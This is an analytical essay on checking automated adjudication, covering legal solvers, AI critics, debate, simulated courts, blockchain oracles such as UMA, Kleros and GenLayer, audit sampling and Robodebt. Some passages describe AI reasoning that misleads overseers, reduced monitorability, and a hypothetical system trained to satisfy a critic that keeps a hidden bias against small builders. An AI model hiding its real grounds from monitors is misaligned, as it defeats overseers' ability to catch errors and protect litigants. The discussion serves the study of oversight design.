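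Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, found the same division of labour in tax law. They used statutes translated by hand into Prolog, a logic programming language. When GPT-5.2 used a solver with these statutes, its share of exactly correct tax calculations rose from 73% to 87.5%, but its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about legal concepts, such as who counts as a dependant, fell from 86% to 80%.

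Solvers were also more stable when the law changed. The researchers altered numbers in the statutes and the cases, then asked yes-or-no questions that required calculation. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 73% when it answered directly and stayed at 95% when it used the solver. The researchers attribute such falls partly to memorisation, because the original test had been public for years. A tribunal that picks a checker by its score on a well-known benchmark may therefore find it less accurate on a new contract or statute.

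Checking a direct answer with a solver catches more errors but also refers many more cases to a professional. In the tax experiment by Jurayj and colleagues, GPT-5 answered directly and also wrote its own Prolog programs. When the two answers had to match, only 6 wrong answers got through, but 48 cases were referred. With the older GPT-4.1, hand-coded statutes and worked examples, no wrong answers got through and 53 cases were referred.

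Solvers do best when the law already resembles a program. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and Wei (2026) had a language model turn tax forms into code, tested each cell against completed returns, and repaired the faulty parts. Their system was fully accurate on 51 unseen returns, while the most advanced language model reached only 66% on its own. But few building contracts spell out a calculation line by line, as tax forms do.

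### Critics, and the gap between reasons and causes

A critic reads the draft alongside the file and looks for mistakes. This could work well for the notice clause, because the critic only has to point out that the notice period runs from awareness of the leak, and a person can confirm that in a minute. But a critic can also accept the draft's assumption that the period runs from the leak itself, and check only whether the draft counted correctly from that date.

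The reasons in the draft may also not be what produced the result. Suppose the system learned from old cases in which small builders usually lost, and it now tends to rule against them. If the parties dispute when a builder should have found a leak, the system can nearly always write a respectable paragraph for the earlier date. A critic could check every sentence and find it defensible, because the size of the firm appears nowhere in the paragraph. If the operator then trained the system to satisfy the critic, the system might learn to write better paragraphs while still ruling against small builders.

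One reason Jurayj and colleagues give for preferring programs is that anyone can inspect the steps by which a program reached its answer, whereas a language model's written reasoning is less closely tied to its answer and can be "deeply misleading". Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, occasionally saw a model playing a judge whose choice of winner seemed to contradict the reasoning it had just written. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its GPT-6 Astra model, which makes it harder to oversee the model by reading its reasoning. Human judges may also write reasons that did not really drive their decisions, and this problem limits any checker that has only the text.

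### Changing a detail and running the case again

Counterfactual tests measure what the system does, so they don't depend on its stated reasons. The tester changes a detail that should make no difference, such as a party's name or sex, and runs the case again. Human judges can't be tested this way because they can't forget the first case. Chesterman treats the ability to run such simulations as a kind of transparency that AI systems offer.

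One changed result proves little, because a model's answers can vary even when its input doesn't. In the tax experiment, two runs of GPT-5 on identical files disagreed in 18 cases out of 100, so a tester has to run each version many times. If a builder loses 40 runs out of 100 under one name and 60 out of 100 under another, the name probably matters. The system might also pick up the information a name conveys from an address or writing style that the tester left unchanged.

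To expose the misread clause, the tester would have to change a fact that should affect the decision. Changing the builder's name would not work, because the builder would lose under either name. But if the builder had discovered the leak on 1 March rather than 10 March, a correct system would switch from accepting the notice to rejecting it. The faulty system would reject it both times, showing that the date of discovery has no effect on its answer. The tribunal could run this test on thousands of files, but somebody would have to think of it first.

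### Debate and simulated courts

In a debate, one model argues for the builder, and its best argument is the phrase "became aware". The judge then has to choose between two readings of the clause, which is easier than noticing unprompted that the draft has chosen the wrong one. If the parties dispute whether an inspection would have revealed the leak, the models can set out the considerations on each side, but the judge still has to decide what was reasonable.

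The danger is that the better advocate wins regardless of the merits. Suttle and Lillis tested this with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of varying ability wrote 1,200 arguments, and 20 configurations of judge models decided a total of 24,000 simulated cases. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each should have won about half its cases if the quality of advocacy made no difference. The stronger advocate won 58–71% of cases on average, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90%. Large commercial models were among the less easily swayed judges, with the stronger advocate winning an average of roughly 60–63% of cases before them.

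These were hard cases with no agreed answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the judge models got more cases wrong. A good judge should also be open to persuasion, and Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some models were hard to persuade only because they couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. A tribunal that uses debate as an internal check can limit the problem by having the same model argue both sides. If the parties bring their own models, the richer party may be able to buy a better one.

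Questions with known answers test accuracy more directly, though the available experiments are not about law. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although that fall could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single AI adviser on claims about Covid and the climate. The adviser helped model judges more than debate did when it was right but made them much less accurate when it was wrong, and debate had a more consistent effect. A critic is in effect a single adviser, so a tribunal that acts on a critic's objections should probably let another model answer them.

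Some researchers simulate an entire court. *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) describes a system with six roles, in which a simulated defendant can appeal, and reports that it predicts charges and sentences better than earlier methods. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) reports that its simulated criminal court beat every alternative at predicting prison terms, probation and fines. However, two simpler simulated courts did not consistently beat a single model answering directly. The paper attributes this to too little interaction between poorly prepared agents, which can confuse the simulated judge. Adding agents therefore does not necessarily add a useful check.

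Both criminal studies measure how closely the simulation matches what real courts did, so a simulated court gets no credit for being right when the real court was wrong. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) instead assesses the quality of the judgments and finds that a five-stage procedure produces better ones than direct drafting. But a language model graded the judgments, so the finding depends on how well that model can check legal work.

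### Arbitration without a human

If software can decide cases well enough, a tribunal might not need a human arbitrator. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, make this case for Arbitrus.ai, an automated arbitration service. Gandall and McLaren are executives of the company behind it, and all the performance claims are the developers' own. They say it already performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They also value predictability, because companies want to know in advance how an arbitrator will read their contracts. Their legal argument rests on the Federal Arbitration Act, which gives private parties in the United States wide freedom to design their own procedure, including how they appoint an arbitrator.

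The developers ran Arbitrus.ai on 100 hypothetical disputes and graded its opinions. They report no hallucinations, no incomplete answers and two ungrounded sources. These results are encouraging, but a system that hallucinated in 3% of cases would have about a 5% chance of producing no hallucinations in 100 cases. More importantly, these three measures mostly concern errors that someone can find by checking a record. An opinion that rejected the builder's claim by counting from 1 March would pass all three.

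Removing the human may also account for less of the saving than the developers suggest. The American Arbitration Association charges $2,500 for its AI-led procedure, including a human arbitrator's pay, although the procedure accepts only small construction claims.

### AI checks on human judges

AI systems can also check decisions that people have written. Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England and Wales, uploads his finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot and asks it to look for inconsistencies, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). He says the chatbot is not always correct but often finds ways to make a judgment clearer. Clerks can do similar work, but the chatbot does it in seconds.

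This is a favourable setting for a critic, because Birss has already decided the case, knows the file and can dismiss a bad suggestion immediately, so false alarms do little harm. He also accepts full responsibility for the result. The check is also modest, since a judgment can be clear and consistent and still misread a contract.

Chinese courts use software more ambitiously, to flag rulings that are unlike earlier ones. Chesterman traces this "abnormal judgment warning" to a campaign for consistency between judges. Courts had previously relied on senior colleagues to review judgments, but this proved impractical and undermined the authority of the judge who had heard the case. Consistency is a reasonable aim, since people in similar situations have a good claim to similar treatment. A judge who is about to impose an unusually long sentence should probably look again first.

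The software measures how unusual a ruling is, which is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. Chesterman objects that if legal systems widely adopted this treatment of law as data, they would move from making decisions to predicting them. Judges who want to avoid warnings have a reason to follow the majority. Their rulings then become part of the data, so the next judge who departs from the pattern looks even more unusual. If most earlier tribunals had counted the 28 days from the start of the leak, the software would warn the judge who correctly counted from 10 March.

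## The case for oracles and validator networks

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can, for example, hold a buyer's payment for bricks and release it to the seller when they arrive. The oracle problem is that the program relies on an oracle to report the delivery, so whoever supplies the report in effect decides who gets the money.

Most of the practical experience comes from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the ways of settling these bets. An automatic data feed is cheap and works well for the price of a cryptocurrency, but it can't handle questions that require interpreting rules or weighing evidence. A trusted operator, such as the exchange Kalshi, can handle them, but it has to deal with every market and everyone has to trust it. The alternative is to pay outsiders to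 propose answers and check each other's proposals. This method comes closest to adjudication, and some of its supporters want to use it for legal disputes.

Their best argument is that an open network checks the operator's power as well as the system's errors. Suppose the operator of the invented tribunal keeps quiet after learning that its system misreads notice clauses. Any outsider who spotted the mistake could challenge the decisions, and the operator couldn't stop them. A successful challenge earns money, so the outsider wouldn't need a sense of public duty, and anyone who defends a false answer risks losing money. *Decentralised Justice* (Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos, 2026) adds that the rules are public and known in advance, and that going to court is impractical for many small cross-border disputes.

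### Optimistic oracles

An optimistic oracle accepts any answer that nobody disputes. The betting platform Polymarket settles markets through one called UMA. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone can dispute the answer by posting an equal bond within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). If nobody disputes the answer, it becomes final, even if nobody has examined it.

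Holders of UMA's token vote on disputes. They must deposit (stake) tokens to vote, and each vote counts in proportion to the tokens staked. DL News explains that votes stay secret until polling ends and that voters in the minority pay a penalty. The vote takes two to four days, and an answer needs 65% to win. Only about 1.5% of proposals reach a vote, so the system uses careful judgement only where people disagree. This resembles human review on request, but anybody can request it.

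How sure does a challenger have to be? Suppose a person with no interest in the case must risk $500 to gain $250. If *p* is the chance of winning the vote, the expected profit is

250*p* − 500(1 − *p*)

which is positive only if *p* is more than two-thirds. This person will leave an answer alone even if they think it is 60% likely to be overturned, so doubtful errors stand. A misdated notice would probably attract a challenge. A poor judgement about when the builder "ought reasonably" to have found a leak might not, because nobody can be confident of how the vote will go. Even someone who is certain that the decision is wrong has to ask whether the voters will agree.

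Finding the errors also costs money. The invented tribunal gets 4% of its decisions wrong, so a person reading files at random would find one error in every 25. Even if they won every challenge, they would earn an average of $10 per file, which doesn't pay for reading a long building contract. Most challenges would come from the losing party. A builder with a $10,000 claim gains $10,250 by winning a challenge and loses $500 by failing, so a challenge is worthwhile if the chance of success is more than about 5%. This assumes that the builder has $500 to spare. A smaller bond would help poorer builders and bring in more outsiders, but would also make it cheaper to challenge correct decisions.

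### Kleros and the notice clause

Kleros, launched in 2018, sends disputes to a jury. Kyriakides and colleagues describe how it works. The parties agree in advance to use it, often through a clause in the smart contract that holds the money. To become jurors, people stake tokens in the kind of case they want to hear, and the software draws jurors at random, with better odds for those who have staked more. The jurors read the evidence and vote confidentially. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, while the others lose money. The losing party can appeal to a larger jury, with more money at stake. After the final round, the smart contract automatically pays the winner.

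Kleros pays anonymous jurors for agreeing with each other. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2022) explains that a flat fee would give them no reason to read the evidence, because they could vote at random and still be paid. The system can't pay them for being right either, because it has no independent record of the right answer. Kleros therefore relies on a Schelling point, the option people choose when they can't communicate and each is trying to guess what the others will choose. If each juror expects the others to look for the truth, voting for the truth is the best way to join the majority.

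Caragiannis and Schwartzbach model this mathematically. Let *Q* be the extra amount a juror expects to earn by voting for the right answer rather than the wrong one, given how the others are likely to vote. In one of their examples, a well-informed juror who puts in effort *x* identifies the right answer with probability 1 − *e*^(−*x*)/2, which rises from 50% with no effort towards 100%. If effort and payment are measured in the same units, the juror will stop working when their accuracy reaches 1 − 1/*Q*. They will be right 75% of the time if *Q* is 4, and 90% of the time if *Q* is 10. If *Q* is 2 or less, they will make no effort.

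However, *Q* depends on the other jurors. If they all vote at random, *Q* is zero and nobody gains by working, whatever the payment rule. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach also prove that for every stable pattern of voting that tends to produce the right answer, there is an equally stable one in which jurors put in the same effort but vote for the opposite answer. They still think the method can work. In their model, jurors learn from the outcomes of similar past cases whether their own judgement tends to match everyone else's. In simulations where most jurors were well informed and the payments were set appropriately, the vote usually produced the right answer.

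Suppose three Kleros jurors hear the notice dispute. One reads the clause carefully and sees that the 28 days run from 10 March, when the builder discovered the leak, but suspects that each of the others is 70% likely to skim the file and count from 1 March. A vote for the builder will be in the majority if at least one of the others also gets it right, which has a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²). A vote against the builder has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of being in the majority. The juror therefore expects to earn more by voting for an answer they know is wrong.

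If the careful juror thought that each of the others was 70% likely to get the date right, the numbers would be reversed and voting honestly would earn more money. *Accord* (2026), a design for a similar system on the Solana blockchain, relies on jurors voting honestly because they believe that the others are independently better than chance at recognising the correct answer. That assumption is reasonable for most questions of fact, but less safe for the notice clause, because the mistaken calculation looks tidy and every date in it is correct.

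An appeal can improve the jurors' incentive. *Accord* pays the jurors in every round according to the final ruling, so a lone juror whose view wins on appeal takes all the money set aside for the first jury. The careful juror has a good reason to vote for the builder if they expect an appeal and think the larger jury will read the clause properly. The builder must also be able to afford the appeal. *Accord* acknowledges that honest jurors can still lose money in a single case.

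### GenLayer's AI validators

GenLayer, a company that offers AI-made decisions to smart contracts, replaces the human voters with AI models. According to the company's *Optimistic Democracy*, the software picks five validators at random and makes one of them the leader. The leader reads the documents and proposes a result. The others do the same work with their own models and vote on whether the leader's result is equivalent to theirs. If most vote yes, the network accepts the result. Otherwise, a new leader proposes one.

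Two models may express the same conclusion in different words, so the developer of each smart contract writes a test of whether the validators' answers are equivalent. For legal analysis, GenLayer suggests that two outputs should identify "the same obligations and risks, with no material differences". If the test compares only the results, it will treat two validators as agreeing when one rejects the builder's claim by counting from 1 March and the other rejects it on the ground that the notice went to the wrong address. The developer can also switch the comparison off to save fees, which leaves one model's answer unchecked.

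Anyone can appeal by posting a bond during a short period after the decision. Additional validators then vote on the existing result. If they reject it, the network doubles the number of validators and appoints a new leader, and all the validators, old and new, vote on the new proposal. This can continue until the whole network is involved. Once the appeals are over, GenLayer describes the result as "permanent and irreversible".

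GenLayer claims that most decisions take under an hour and cost less than a dollar, while a UMA dispute can take 98 hours and cost between $4,000 and $100,000. It also claims to be more accurate, but gives no error rates. It bases this claim on Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes that requires the voters' mistakes to be independent.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026), a study by independent researchers, tested whether AI models could replace UMA's voters. The researchers gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and told them to use only information from before the vote. The best model matched UMA's final answer in 89.6% of cases, and GPT-4o matched it in 78.4%. This suggests that models could often reproduce the vote more quickly. But the researchers treated UMA's answer as correct, so a model was marked wrong whenever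 it correctly disagreed with the voters.

### The price of a vote

A vote is safe only while corrupting it costs more than the outcome is worth to the attacker. In a betting market, an attacker can buy the losing side's shares for almost nothing once the true result is clear. If voters then name that side the winner, those shares pay out in full.

To deter attackers, UMA's designers rely on the cost of buying enough tokens to control a vote. But UMA penalises voters in the minority, so a successful attack penalises the honest voters instead of the attacker. The attacker loses money only if the scandal lowers the token's price. The survey paper *SoK* (2025) points out that such a fall would also make the next attack cheaper.

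Liu and colleagues compared the money at stake in about 3,000 disputed Polymarket markets with the value of the tokens available for voting. In 24 of them, an attacker could have gained more than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote, even if every staked token had been voted. That is less than 1% of the markets, but an attacker can choose which markets to attack.

A court or tribunal would also have to consider the combined value of all the cases that the same voters decide. Tokens worth $50,000 might protect a single $10,000 claim, but if an attacker with a controlling share could decide 1,000 such claims at once, the outcomes would be worth $10 million. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a security condition that adds up the possible gains across every case the attacker could corrupt.

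Ownership of UMA tokens is also concentrated. *SoK* found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest more than 65%, enough to pass any answer. In May 2026 a Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. At least 60% of active voters could be linked to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, a voter had a financial stake in the result, a conflict that would normally require a judge to step down.

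These findings weaken the claim that no single operator controls the answer. A large token holder can dominate the votes without owning the platform, and the losing party can't vote that holder out.

### What happened on Polymarket

Most UMA disputes are fairly routine. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 votes held before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in the verdict "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the market's rules allowed it. Challenges work well for such mistakes because anyone can check the proposal against the date in the rules. DL News reports that UMA has settled thousands of disputes without incident. A few very large markets have gone less smoothly.

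In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trading let people bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No agreement had been reached, but the market's implied probability of "Yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, according to CoinDesk (2025). Somebody disputed the "Yes" answer, but voters upheld it. Crypto Valley Journal reports that one actor used 25% of the voting power. Many users suspected manipulation. The market paid out on "Yes" despite the dispute, although public evidence showed that the answer was wrong.

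The next big dispute was about the meaning of "suit". In a market with $242 million in trading, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear one before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that 93.25% of the vote on 4 July was for "No", which became the final answer four days later. Traders complained that a few token holders controlled the vote, while UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation. The large majority doesn't settle the argument, because voters are penalized for being in the minority and might have voted "No" either because they thought the outfit was not a suit or because they expected everybody else to vote that way.

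A 2026 dispute raised almost the same question as the builder's notice. Polymarket traders bet on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May. It sold 32 coins between 26 and 31 May but announced the sale on 1 June. The dispute was over whether the sale counted from when it happened or from when the public could confirm it. Polymarket announced that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify. Frances reports in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* that the platform added this note after the dispute had emerged and most of the trading had taken place.

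By then, trading had passed $85 million, according to Bitcoinist's *Polymarket Users Cry Foul After $85 Million Bet On MicroStrategy's Bitcoin Sale*. The market ended in a "No" ruling, and traders sued Polymarket over it, according to a July report cited by Liu and colleagues. That same month, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation. Whatever the courts decide, the case shows that an operator can have considerable influence without voting, by publishing its own reading of the rules before the voters decide.

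Other disputes have involved even more money. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that traders were arguing over whether an interim agreement met a market's requirement for a "permanent" peace. Bitcoinist, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Polymarket has also been expanding, so the share of its markets that end in a dispute may not have risen.

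Polymarket is testing a system that can take answers from UMA, the data provider Chainlink and other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that new markets should switch to it on 2 November. Simple price questions may then need fewer votes, but somebody will still have to settle questions of interpretation, such as what clothing counts as a suit.

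There is less evidence about Kleros. It had allegedly settled more than 1,000 disputes by 2022 (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach 2022), but that count doesn't show how many rulings were right. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, so the claim that its jurors converge on the truth was still a conjecture then.

A Kleros ruling is easiest to enforce when a smart contract already holds the money, and harder when the winner has to collect it through a court. Asanaliyev (2026) writes in *Digital Judgment* that American courts do not formally recognize blockchain-based judgments, although he thinks they should enforce those that meet strict standards of authentication and due process.

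### How well do these systems suit law?

Critics object that voters are paid for agreeing with each other rather than for being correct. Defenders can reply that the two usually coincide, because the truth is the easiest thing for strangers to agree on. The record supports this for simple questions, such as whether a proposal came too early. The Ukraine market shows what can happen when a few people hold enough votes to make a different answer the safer guess. Spreading the tokens among more people would reduce that danger but would not help the careful juror in the notice dispute, who votes against the builder because they expect two honest colleagues to mistakenly do the same.

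These systems have more trouble applying legal standards than settling facts. Kyriakides and colleagues think majority agreement is a reasonable guide to the right answer in factual disputes, but a poor one where people have to weigh competing values or apply complex law. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions from their security model because it would be unfair to punish voters for a wrong answer when no correct answer exists.

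The defenders have a fairly good argument that jurors can apply standards such as "ought reasonably". These standards depend on what a sensible person would have done, and common law systems have long put such questions to juries of ordinary people. But Kleros's jurors are volunteers who own its tokens and know how to use a blockchain, and those with more tokens serve more often. They may have little idea of how often a careful builder inspects a pipe. Kleros can set up specialised courts, but staking tokens in a construction court does not prove that a juror understands construction.

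Another reply is that the parties should write clearer rules. Liu and colleagues recommend stating the data sources, cut-off times and treatment of unusual cases in advance. This would have prevented the Strategy dispute. But it is hard to tell which rules need this detail. When Wen and colleagues asked AI models to predict from the rules alone which markets would end in a dispute, the best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. People who draft building contracts also use words like "reasonably" on purpose, because nobody can list every way a pipe might leak.

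A vote alone also doesn't explain the decision. Kyriakides and colleagues note that Kleros jurors don't always write detailed reasons. A builder who loses by two votes to one may not know whether the majority counted from the wrong date, which makes it hard to judge whether an appeal is worth the money. Defenders answer that the parties can inspect the rules, the selection of jurors and the votes, which may be enough for a small claim. A network could also require each juror to write a short explanation, but this would make decisions slower and more expensive.

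Automatic payment creates the most practical problem. Suppose a smart contract holds the $10,000 that the builder is claiming. The jury counts from 1 March, and the program immediately returns the money to the owner. The builder has a 60% chance of showing in court that the notice was in time. If the smart contract still held the money, the case would be worth an average of $6,000 to the builder, before legal costs. But if the builder has only a 30% chance of recovering the money after winning, perhaps because the owner is abroad or has spent it, that average falls to $1,800. The builder can still sue, but it may not be worth the legal costs.

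Defenders reply that speed protects winners too. A builder who wins gets paid at once and doesn't have to chase an owner who appeals just to delay payment. Kyriakides and colleagues also count predictable enforcement as an advantage, particularly where the disputed property is already on a blockchain. These arguments are strong for small claims, where few people would go to court anyway. For larger claims, the smart contract could hold the money until the deadline for a court challenge has passed, although this would slow payment.

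Liu and colleagues propose a compromise. The winner receives the money immediately, but the voters' tokens stay locked for a further period, during which anyone can post a bond and ask a trusted reviewer to examine the result. If the reviewer finds that the vote was wrong, the voters who supported it lose tokens, which are used to compensate the people harmed. Dishonest voters could then be penalized even when they are in the majority, unlike under UMA's rules. But the reviewer, who is outside the vote, would have the final say, so somebody has to choose that reviewer and make sure that large token holders can't influence the choice. The lock lasts 48 hours in the simulations, which would be much too short for an ordinary court appeal.

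## The case for overseeing the whole system rather than each decision

Human reviewers, validators and most AI checkers examine decisions one at a time. If one of them notices that the invented tribunal's system counted the builder's 28 days from the wrong date, the builder wins, but the system will probably make the same mistake in the next notice dispute. Supporters of institutional oversight therefore want a standing body to test, audit and, if necessary, suspend the whole system.

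Some errors are visible only across many cases. If the system tends to rule against small builders when the evidence is evenly balanced, as in the earlier example, a reviewer reading one decision at a time may find each one defensible. But somebody who compared 500 close cases might find that small builders lost 70% of theirs and large builders 45%. This wouldn't prove bias, because small builders may keep worse records, but it would be a good reason to investigate.

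### Who would do the overseeing

In courts covered by the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, the obvious overseers are the judges who use the systems. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, examines the skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to this work. She concludes that oversight is too big a task for judges who review individual outputs, and proposes involving judges differently. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, which describes a doctoral project on the same subject, raises a concern about consistency. If one judge always corrects the system's notice calculations and another never does, the builder's result depends on which judge gets the file, and the court loses one of its reasons for automating.

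Judges also can't repair the software and can only keep correcting its results. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), a paper from Tilburg University, argues that responsibility should not rest on judges alone because they may not fully control these systems. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies that combine human design with human review. Such a body could trace the builder's problem to how the system reads notice clauses and have that changed.

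The body for the invented tribunal might consist of two judges, a construction lawyer, a statistician, a software tester, and one representative each for builders and owners. The lawyers would decide what counts as an error, and the statistician would choose which files to read. The operator should not appoint the members or control their budget. The body would also need the power to suspend the system, since otherwise it could find errors but not act as a check on power.

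To give US courts a role in overseeing federal agencies' AI, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes requiring a "Model and System Dossier" that records a system's purpose, data, error rates, known weaknesses and changes, along with the officials responsible for it. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 "high-impact" ones, and judges can't evaluate the software themselves. Courts could ask an agency to explain each decision, but Caputo thinks this would encourage plausible explanations that have little to do with how the system reached its answer.

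Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical parts of an agency's decisions were reasonable if the agency kept a proper dossier, tested and monitored its system, and had an independent body verify this. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the audit missed, but not just by asserting that AI is untrustworthy. The agency would also have to update the dossier and give notice if it changed the system enough to affect its results or reasoning. For example, a new version that counted notice periods from the leak instead of its discovery would in effect change the rule.

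Caputo would divide the auditing among several bodies. Specialists inside each agency would prepare and check the dossier, but they might have the same blind spots as their colleagues. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, and the agencies' inspectors general would therefore check from outside. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could help set technical standards. A central office, perhaps within the White House budget office, would concentrate on the systems with the most serious effects. Most of the people doing this work would be auditors and technical staff, so they would need lawyers to identify wrong legal conclusions.

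Deferring to audits suits judges' skills, because they can establish whether an audit followed the required procedure more easily than whether software works. But it also means that a weak audit could protect thousands of bad decisions.

### How many decisions to check

The invented tribunal gets 4% of its decisions wrong. If the oversight body reads *n* decisions chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one error is

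1 − 0.96^*n*

which reaches 95% when *n* is 74. At five hours per file, this takes 370 hours. If all 74 decisions are right, the body can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 4%. Finding one error says much less, because a system with a 2% error rate would also produce at least one in 78% of such samples.

Measuring the error rate takes far more work. To estimate it to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the body needs about

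1.96² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.01² ≈ 1,475

decisions. About 1,290 would be enough if it only wanted the rate for one year's 10,000 cases, since the sample would then be a large share of the total. At five hours per file, the larger sample would take 7,375 hours, well over the 5,000 hours of human review that the tribunal can afford in a year.

Both figures hold only if auditors recognise an error when they see it. Suppose the body saves money by spending half an hour on each file, and its auditors perform like the tribunal's half-hour reviewers, who notice 25% of the errors and object to 0.5% of the correct decisions. The chance of spotting a real error in 74 files would fall from 95% to 52%. In the larger sample, the auditors would report an error rate of about 1.5% instead of 4%. Reading more files at the same speed would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

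Random samples are also bad at finding errors concentrated in a small group of cases. Suppose only 50 of the 10,000 claims depend on a notice clause, and the system gets 40 of them wrong. A random sample of 74 decisions has only a 26% chance of including any of those 40. A sample of 1,475 would include about six of them among some 59 errors in total, and the auditors might not notice what the six had in common. If the body picked five notice disputes at random, it would almost certainly find the problem. The body should therefore sample each type of dispute separately, although somebody first has to think of notice disputes as a type. Auditors can use complaints and appeals to help decide where to look.

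*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) found a similar concentration outside law. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. Each version matched the human coders on 68–70% of questions. But on the 60 questions that the coders had classed as being about public lands, 440 of the 480 answers across the eight versions differed from theirs. The coders may sometimes have been wrong, since a question can concern several topics, but the overall score did not reveal the gap.

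Leaving out difficult cases makes a system look better. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight versions agreed, the main version's measured accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed. This also removed half of the public lands questions from the test. An operator could raise a system's measured accuracy the same way by excluding "disputed" cases from an audit, so the oversight body should choose the sample itself.

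The rule that sends cases to human reviewers can also skew an audit. In the earlier example of flagged cases, the invented tribunal's reviewers received 1,000 of the 10,000 files, and these contained 160 of the 400 errors. An auditor who read only those files would put the system's error rate at 16%, and one who read only the other 9,000 would put it at 2.7%, when the actual rate is 4%. The body has to sample both groups to estimate how often the system is wrong.

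A rule that sounds precise may also have unpredictable effects. Yorke tested a rule that flagged every answer with a confidence score below 0.99, and it flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the version. The invented tribunal would have to review between 90 and 4,100 files a year. The version that flagged the fewest answers wrote out its reasoning first, and its score may have been taken before the final answer, so it might not have measured confidence in that answer. A promise that "a human reviews uncertain cases" therefore means little until somebody has tested how the system identifies those cases.

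Official guidance leaves many of these choices to the organisations. Yorke cites a British testing framework whose example standard is that reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The invented tribunal would pass with 96%, even if its system got nearly every notice dispute wrong.

### Robodebt

Many people found the error in Australia's Robodebt scheme, but it took years for anyone to stop the error. The government used automated data-matching to claim back supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. A researcher who reported to the royal commission on the scheme explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings, which students and people without standard full-time hours often don't have.

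A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then stop working and claim benefits. Averaging those earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives an income of A$500 a fortnight. Even if the student truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, the calculation makes it look as if they hid A$500 each fortnight.

The Department of Social Services warned in January and February 2015 that the Robodebt plan might need new legislation, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The government introduced the scheme later that year anyway. It had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

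People could challenge their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that using averaging to raise debts was unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the royal commission's count of similar cases. In 431 cases, some as early as 2016, the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate. In another 114, it accepted averaging without considering the relevant law. The government kept using averaging even though 79% of these rulings went against the method.

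Each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, could accept the loss and keep sending the same demands to everyone else. The tribunal held first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them. An appeal to the second level would have made the cases public, but the department did not appeal. The commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning".

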